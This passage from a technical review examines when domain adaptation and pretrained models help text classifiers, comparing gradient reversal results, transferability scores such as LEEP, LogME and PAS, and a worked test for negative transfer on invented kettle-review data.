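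The 0.9-point deficit is less than one review, because the test has 75 reviews for each reviewer and each review changes that reviewer's accuracy by 1.3 points. Sagawa and colleagues also retrained the model with the true labels for the extra reviews, and it reached only 56.4, so unlabelled reviews could have added at most about 2 points. Continued pretraining on the same reviews did not help either (53.9). Sagawa and colleagues suggest that BERT's pretraining text is already more like product reviews than like the scientific papers on which continued pretraining had worked well.

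Poor tuning probably doesn't explain the null result. Sagawa and colleagues chose settings using labelled reviews from another group of unseen reviewers, which is more help than most developers would have. Their implementation of adversarial training also beat source-only training on a standard image benchmark with a shift from photographs to sketches.

Clinical notes differ much more from BERT's pretraining text, yet the outcome was similar. In *Does BERT need domain adaptation for clinical negation detection?*, Lin, Bethard and colleagues (2020) tested whether models could tell if a note affirms or denies a finding, as in "no sign of pneumonia". Across four collections of notes, domain adaptation sometimes helped, but plain BERT did best on average. The gains from BERT and from adaptation were not additive, and Lin and colleagues infer that BERT already represents negation in a general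 way. This is plausible because the words that mark negation are mostly ordinary English, even when the findings have specialist names.

### Frozen models on nearby and distant text

Tran and colleagues tested newer models in July 2026 and kept the pretrained weights frozen, so gradient reversal could change only a small network of about 6 million weights on top. The frozen models were three sizes of Qwen3-Embedding (0.6, 4 and 8 billion weights), RoBERTa, and FinBERT, a BERT model trained further on financial text. The small network learned to tell favourable text from unfavourable using about 72,000 Yelp and Amazon reviews.

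Tran and colleagues compared six combinations of gradient reversal, MMD and a contrastive loss that pulls together source reviews with the same label. They used the same loss weights for every model, with 0.1 for gradient reversal. The two target domains were film reviews from SST-2 and sentences from financial news.

Adaptation gave no useful improvement on film reviews. Across four of the frozen models and five combinations of losses, it changed macro F1 by between −0.028 and +0.003. The source-only scores were already between 0.856 and 0.928.

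Financial news gave larger and stranger effects.

| Losses added | Qwen 0.6B | Qwen 4B | Qwen 8B (3 seeds) | FinBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.309 | 0.632 | 0.421 | 0.902 |
| Gradient reversal | 0.389 | 0.708 | 0.428 | 0.796 |
| MMD | 0.442 | 0.728 | 0.331 | 0.923 |
| Contrastive | 0.549 | 0.613 | 0.399 | 0.978 |
| Gradient reversal and MMD | 0.637 | 0.665 | 0.412 | 0.891 |
| All three | 0.537 | 0.689 | 0.428 | 0.763 |

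Gradient reversal raised the smallest model's score from 0.309 to 0.389, and adding MMD raised it to 0.637. But gradient reversal lowered FinBERT's score from 0.902 to 0.796. Tran and colleagues conclude that adaptation helps when the frozen model does not cover the target domain, and that gradient reversal harms a specialised model by suppressing the financial features that made it useful.

The evidence for this rule is limited. The financial test has only 93 sentences, 61% of them favourable, and the adaptation losses used those same sentences without their labels. Labelling every sentence favourable would give a macro F1 of 0.38, and labelling every sentence unfavourable would give 0.28. The smallest model's rise from 0.309 to 0.389 could therefore come from a switch from almost always predicting unfavourable to almost always predicting favourable, without any improvement in telling the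 classes apart. The later rise to 0.637 is too large to explain this way.

FinBERT's drop corresponds to roughly ten more mistakes and was measured with only one seed. The 8-billion-weight model was the only one run with several seeds, and its standard deviation between runs was up to 0.118, which is larger than FinBERT's drop. The baseline of 0.902 may also be unreliable, because the public release of this FinBERT had already been trained on labelled sentences from the collection that supplied the test, so its frozen features may partly encode the answers. Tran and colleagues do not discuss this.

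The training order mattered more than any loss. When Tran and colleagues adapted the 8-billion-weight model to film reviews and then to financial news, using all three losses, it scored 0.944. When they used the same losses but adapted it to financial news alone, it averaged 0.428. A gap this large suggests that the small network often failed to train properly in the shorter runs, so some of the apparent benefit of adaptation may come from avoiding that failure.

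### What separates the gains from the losses

Several groups have run gradient reversal on the four Amazon categories. The table lists their results in order of source-only accuracy. The groups used different test reviews and amounts of training data, so only comparisons within a row are fair.

| Study | Model | Source-only | Gradient reversal | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | RoBERTa | 82.9 | 83.9 | +1.0 |
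| Ryu and Lee | BERT | 85.9 | 84.4 | −1.5 |
| Du and colleagues | BERT | 88.25 | 88.56 | +0.31 |
| Long and colleagues | BERT | 88.7 | 88.9 | +0.2 |
| Du and colleagues | BERT after post-training | 89.37 | 90.12 | +0.75 |
| Wright and Augenstein | DistilBERT, three source categories | 89.5 | 89.3 | −0.2 |
| Karouzos and colleagues | BERT after continued pretraining | 90.78 | 87.68 | −3.10 |
| Wright and Augenstein | BERT, three source categories | 91.0 | 90.6 | −0.4 |

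No gain exceeds one point, and the three strongest baselines all lost accuracy. Ryu and Lee's baseline was among the weakest but still lost 1.5 points, so baseline strength only roughly predicts whether adversarial training helps. Karouzos and colleagues scored higher with continued pretraining alone than Du and colleagues did with their complete method, though with about five times as much unlabelled text.

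The size of the adversarial weight does not separate the studies where adversarial training helped from those where it didn't. Du and colleagues let the weight rise to 1 and saw gains, Karouzos and colleagues tuned it to 0.01 and got worse results, and Wright and Augenstein fixed it at 0.003 and saw almost no effect. In the 20 BERT experiments by Vernikos and colleagues, the best weight was 0.1 in ten and ranged from 0.0001 to 0.01 in the rest. On RTE, it differed a thousandfold between two unlabelled collections. The true optimum should not change that much when only the unlabelled text changes, so many of these weights probably reflect noise.

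In Wright and Augenstein's tests, attaching the domain discriminator to a lower layer instead of the top layer raised scores by 0.2 to 0.3 points in all four comparisons. A discriminator on a lower layer sends its reversed gradient only to the layers beneath it, so the upper layers can still recover what the task needs. Even so, three of the four lower-layer models scored below their baseline.

Adding a second objective seems to matter more than the weight of the adversarial loss or the layer it is applied to. Gradient reversal worked better when combined with Du and colleagues' category task, the contrastive loss in *EAGLE*, or Ryu and Lee's distillation. Each of these trains the encoder to keep information that it could otherwise discard under gradient reversal. Adding a loss can also hurt, as Tran and colleagues' smallest model did worse with all three losses than with only gradient reversal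 and MMD.

The better a pretrained model already covers the target domain, the less any adaptation can add. There was almost no room for improvement on film reviews and new Amazon customers, but a small general model had a lot of room to improve on financial news. Room for improvement does not guarantee that adaptation will help, however. HuBERT's features transferred badly between languages, yet gradient reversal made the speech classifiers 8.2 points worse on average.

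The studies also differ in the labels they used for tuning, and such labels do not always help. Sagawa and colleagues had labelled data from unseen reviewers and found no gain. Vernikos and colleagues found several gains, but they scored their models on the same data they had tuned on. A developer without target labels cannot tune in either way. Miller, Laparra and Bethard (2021) met this problem in *Domain adaptation in practice*, when they built a system to extract drug timelines from health records. Adaptation improved each component on its own, but they could not improve the whole system because it was difficult to choose among models.

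## Can one tell in advance whether a pretrained model will help?

Scores that take little compute can help a developer choose among pretrained models, but they do not predict whether the chosen model will beat the same network trained from scratch. Finding that out requires training both on labelled target data, using a subsample if necessary.

### How close is the text?

For text, the simplest predictor of whether a pretrained model will help is the model's own loss on the target text. The developer hides words in that text, as in BERT's pretraining, and averages the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives each hidden word. A loss of 2.3 means that the right word typically gets a probability of about 10%. Vernikos and colleagues compared this loss with the gains from adversarial training.

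Zheng and colleagues instead ran a general BERT and a legal BERT on each task before any fine-tuning and defined the task's "domain specificity" as the average difference in their losses. Calculating it requires a model already pretrained on the domain, so a developer cannot use it to decide whether to build one.

Vocabulary overlap needs no model. Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Quattoni (2025), in *Domain Pre-training Impact on Representations*, count n-grams, which are single words and short runs of words. If $N_t$ is the set of distinct n-grams in the target text and $N_c$ the set in the pretraining corpus, the overlap is

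$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|N_t \cap N_c|}{|N_t|}$$

The researchers continued BERT's pretraining on each of seven corpora and measured how much its features improved on nine tasks. The rank correlation between coverage and improvement was 0.55 to 0.76, depending on the tasks and the measure of feature quality. They did not fine-tune the models, so the effect on a finished classifier is unknown. Coverage also ignores concept shift, since a word like "predictable" counts as shared even when it signals opposite verdicts in the two domains.

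Measures of closeness can also disagree. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), which tested specialised pretraining on music, chemistry and proofs, reports that three measures of distance from web text gave conflicting results about which domain was closest. Only the loss after fine-tuning ranked the three domains correctly, and a developer can't measure that until the model has been fine-tuned.

### LEEP and LogME

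Transferability scores use labelled target examples to judge a model's features without training it. Nguyen, Hassner and colleagues (2020), in *LEEP*, start from a classifier trained on some other set of labels:

1. Run the classifier on every target example $x_i$ and record the probability $\theta(x_i)_z$ that it gives to each of its own labels $z$.
2. Use the true target labels to estimate $\hat P(y\mid z)$, how often target label $y$ goes with source label $z$.
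3. Predict each target label by combining the two, and average the log-probability of the right answer:

$$\text{LEEP} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\sum_{z}\hat P(y_i\mid z)\,\theta(x_i)_z$$

Suppose a film-review classifier gives two favourable kettle reviews probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7 of being favourable, and two unfavourable ones 0.3 and 0.1. Then $\hat P$ pairs each film label with the matching kettle label 80% of the time. The correct labels get probabilities of 0.74, 0.62, 0.62 and 0.74, so LEEP is −0.39, compared with −0.69 for giving each label a probability of 0.5. If the classifier's favourable and unfavourable probabilities were swapped, LEEP would be the same, because step 2 would learn to reverse them.

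LEEP needs a source classifier, which rules out a model like BERT that learned by predicting hidden words. You, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *LogME*, work from the features alone. They freeze the model, compute the feature matrix $F$ for the labelled target examples, and ask how probable the labels $y$ are under a linear output layer with weights $w$, averaged over all possible weights:

$$p(y\mid F) = \int p(y\mid F,w)\,p(w)\,dw$$

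The prior $p(w)$ and the noise in the labels are both Gaussian, and the algorithm picks the two widths that make $p(y\mid F)$ largest. LogME is the logarithm of that maximum, divided by the number of examples. Scoring with only the best $w$ would give high scores to features that let the output layer memorise the labels.

LogME took 1,157 seconds for one small RoBERTa model on MNLI, nearly all of it to extract features. Fine-tuning the model with a hyperparameter search took 100,200 seconds.

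### How often do the scores pick the right model?

Researchers usually test a score by comparing how it ranks the models with how they rank after fine-tuning. Kendall's $\tau$ is 1 if the two rankings agree on every pair of models and −1 if they disagree on every pair, so the share of pairs in the right order is $(\tau+1)/2$. Most papers use a version that gives the top models more weight, for which the conversion is only approximate.

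*Evidence > Intuition* (Bassignana, Müller-Eberstein et al., 2022) independently tested LogME on seven BERT-style models and ten language tasks. LogME's rankings correlated positively with the results in 30 of 32 setups. In 20 setups the correlation was above 0.41, which means LogME put about 71% or more of model pairs in the right order, compared with 50% by chance. Picking the single best of seven models is harder than ordering a pair. LogME did worse when the whole model was fine-tuned, because fine-tuning changes the features LogME scores. It was still more reliable than 12 language-processing practitioners, whose rankings correlated negatively with the results three times as often. An adapted version of LEEP did poorly in preliminary tests.

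Tests on images are less encouraging. *How stable are Transferability Metrics evaluations?* (Agostinelli, Pándy and colleagues, 2022) compared five scores in 715,000 experiments that varied the models, targets and measures of agreement. LogME was the best score in 56% of the experiments on choosing a source dataset, but in only 17% of those on choosing an architecture. A variant of LEEP was best in 73% of the architecture experiments and 4% of the source-dataset experiments.

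Even a high correlation may mean little. *How NOT to benchmark your SITE metric* (Singh, Hess and Vanschoren, 2025) tested a fixed ranking of models, ordered mainly by size, that ignored the target data. On the standard image benchmark, this ranking had an average correlation of 0.91, against 0.57 for LogME, the best real score. The largest networks win on almost every dataset there, so the benchmark mostly measures whether a score ranks large networks highly. When only one model per family was kept, no score was reliable across datasets.

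The scores also depend on what the models were pretrained on. Kazemi, Rezvani and Baktashmotlagh (2025), in *Benchmarking Transferability*, found that the average correlation of ETran, a leading score, fell from 0.562 for models pretrained on ImageNet to 0.143 for those pretrained on CIFAR-100.

With little target data, a transferability score's ranking of pretrained models can be mostly noise. Claßen, Sourget and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of transferability estimation metrics for medical imaging*, drew five random samples of about 27 breast ultrasound images. One such score, LogME, ranked a network pretrained on blood cells first among 12 candidates in four samples and last in the fifth. The network's rank after fine-tuning also varied, from 3rd to 6th to 10th depending on the sample. Across eight medical datasets, none of the seven scores tested agreed well with the fine-tuning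 results.

For larger language models, the simplest way to predict performance after fine-tuning is to test the model beforehand. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) reports that this works for some benchmarks but not others. The correlation between accuracy before and after fine-tuning was 0.99 on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. On MNLI it was −0.34 for models with 240 million weights and 0.53 for models with 1 billion.

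### Ranking models does not predict a loss to training from scratch

Even a perfect ranking would only identify the best of the pretrained candidates, and all of them might do worse than no pretraining. Claßen and colleagues point out that current scores are built on the assumption that transfer helps. On each of three sets of abdominal CT scans, they got better results by training only on that set than by fine-tuning any of their pretrained networks on it. The margins were tiny and the training setups differed, so this is weak evidence of negative transfer, but no score could have indicated that it was possible.

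Scoring an untrained network as one of the candidates would not fix this, because LogME would measure its random features, whereas a network trained from scratch learns its own. A score computed on frozen features would also have missed the loss of the EEG model LUNA, which appeared only after full fine-tuning.

Whether pretraining helps also depends on the amount of target data. *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks* (2025) analyses a simplified network in which training from scratch can become better once data are plentiful, if the target task is partly aligned with noise in the pretrained features. A comparison on a small sample can therefore miss negative transfer that would appear on the full dataset.

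### PAS: a score without target labels

LEEP and LogME need target labels, so they cannot be used for unsupervised domain adaptation. For that setting, Diniz, de Faria Júnior and Ester (2026) proposed the Potential Adaptability Score in *PAS*. It needs labelled source data, unlabelled target data and a pretrained model, but no training.

The pretrained model turns every example into a feature vector. For each class, the method averages the source vectors to get a class centre. It then measures the cosine distance (one minus the cosine of the angle) from each target example to every centre. If $d_{1i}$ is the distance from target example $i$ to the nearest centre and $d_{2i}$ the distance to the next nearest, the score over $n_T$ target examples is

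$$\text{PAS} = \frac{1}{n_T}\sum_{i=1}^{n_T}\frac{d_{2i}-d_{1i}}{d_{2i}}$$

A kettle review at distance 0.30 from the average favourable book review and 0.40 from the average unfavourable one contributes 0.25 to PAS, even if the reviewer hated the kettle. PAS measures how clearly the target examples fall into the source classes, but not whether they fall into the right ones.

Diniz and colleagues collected published accuracies of many adaptation methods on four image benchmarks and averaged them for each combination of source, target and pretrained model. The table gives the rank correlation of each measure with that average. The last column is for a version of PAS that uses the true target labels.

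| Benchmark | MMD | A-distance | PAS | PAS with true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home (65 classes) | 0.51 | 0.17 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Office-31 (31 classes) | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| ImageCLEF (12 classes) | −0.08 | −0.07 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| DomainNet (345 classes) | −0.03 | 0.06 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| All four pooled | 0.37 | −0.16 | 0.88 | 0.91 |

A-distance did badly here, as it did for UDALM on Amazon reviews. It is the same in both directions between two domains, but accuracy often differs by direction. The pooled 0.88 for PAS overstates how useful it is to a developer, who has only one target, because part of that figure comes from telling hard benchmarks from easy ones.

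On Office-Home, with six pretrained models and four targets, PAS picked the best of three source domains in 18 of 24 cases, and its other picks were at most 1.9 points worse than the best. However, with every model it picked real-world photographs, or product pictures when the photographs were the target, so a fixed rule would have done equally well.

PAS worked less well for choosing the pretrained model. It was highest for the vision transformer ViT-Base in all 12 transfers, but another transformer, Swin-Base, was the most accurate in all 12, by 2.0 to 5.5 points over ViT-Base. This comparison is rough because the published accuracies may come from different adaptation methods for different models. When Diniz and colleagues ran two adaptation methods themselves on two hard transfers, higher PAS went with higher accuracy.

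Diniz and colleagues describe ImageCLEF as the benchmark where PAS fails. Many of its pictures contain several objects, so an image can be very close to the centre for one object while its label names another. The low value for the true-label version on DomainNet has a different cause. In the paper's figures, sketches are the easiest target and photographs the hardest for all three transformers, the reverse of the order for the convolutional network, so source and target have probably been swapped for the transformers.

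Diniz and colleagues tested PAS only on images. PAS predicts accuracy after adaptation, so a high value does not mean that adaptation will beat the source-only baseline or that pretraining will beat training from scratch.

### A cheap test, in order

A developer with labelled target data can answer the question directly, starting with the cheapest model.

| Step | What to train | What would count as negative transfer |
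|---|---|---|
| 1 | A linear model on simple features, such as word counts | Nothing yet; this is the score a transformer has to beat |
| 2 | A new output layer on frozen pretrained features | A lower score than the same layer on the same network frozen at random weights |
| 3 | The whole pretrained network, with several seeds | An average below step 2 shows that fine-tuning did harm, but not that pretraining did |
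| 4 | The same network from random weights, on a subsample | An average clearly above that of the fine-tuned network on the same subsample |

Only step 4 tests for negative transfer in the strict sense, and only if the network trained from scratch gets its own learning rate and schedule. Running step 4 at two sizes shows whether the gap is closing.

Suppose the shop has 6,000 labelled kettle reviews for training and 2,000 for testing. These invented results are accuracies, with the standard deviation over five seeds in brackets.

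| Model | 1,500 reviews | 3,000 reviews | 6,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | – | – | 84.2 |
| Frozen random weights | – | – | 71.0 |
| Frozen pretrained features | – | – | 82.5 |
| Full fine-tuning | 84.0 (0.9) | 86.1 (0.8) | 87.6 (0.7) |
| From scratch | 74.5 (1.6) | 80.4 (1.2) | – |

The frozen features do worse than word counts, but full fine-tuning beats word counts by 3.4 points, so the frozen-feature result alone would be a poor reason to drop the transformer. Pretraining adds 9.5 points with 1,500 reviews and 5.7 with 3,000. If the gain shrinks by the same proportion when the data doubles again, it will be about 3.4 points at 6,000 reviews, so the shop can skip the full run from scratch. Five seeds are enough to detect gaps this wide, but not a difference of one point.

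Now suppose that the network trained from scratch had scored 82.0 with 1,500 reviews and 88.0 with 3,000, with the same spreads. Pretraining would look helpful on the smaller sample and harmful on the larger one. The standard error of the 1.9-point deficit is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8^2+1.2^2}{5}} \approx 0.64$$

so the deficit is about three standard errors and counts as negative transfer. Before dropping the pretrained weights, the shop should rerun both networks at a few learning rates.

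### When the target has no labels

If the shop has labels only for books, it can train every model in the table but cannot finish the test. Suppose the fine-tuned network scores 91.0 on held-out book reviews and the one trained from scratch scores 84.5. With those same book scores, the two might score 86 and 81 on kettle reviews, so that pretraining helps, or 79 and 81, so that it hurts.

PAS or vocabulary coverage can still help choose among pretrained models or source categories. The shop can also test transfer on another labelled category, for example by training on books and testing on DVDs, but it then has to assume that transfer to kettles will work as it does to DVDs.

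Labelling a few hundred kettle reviews is more informative. If two models disagree on 15% of reviews, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy on 300 labelled reviews is about $\sqrt{0.15/300}$, or 2.2 points. So 300 labels are enough to detect the 5-point gain in the invented example, but detecting the 2-point loss would take about 1,500.
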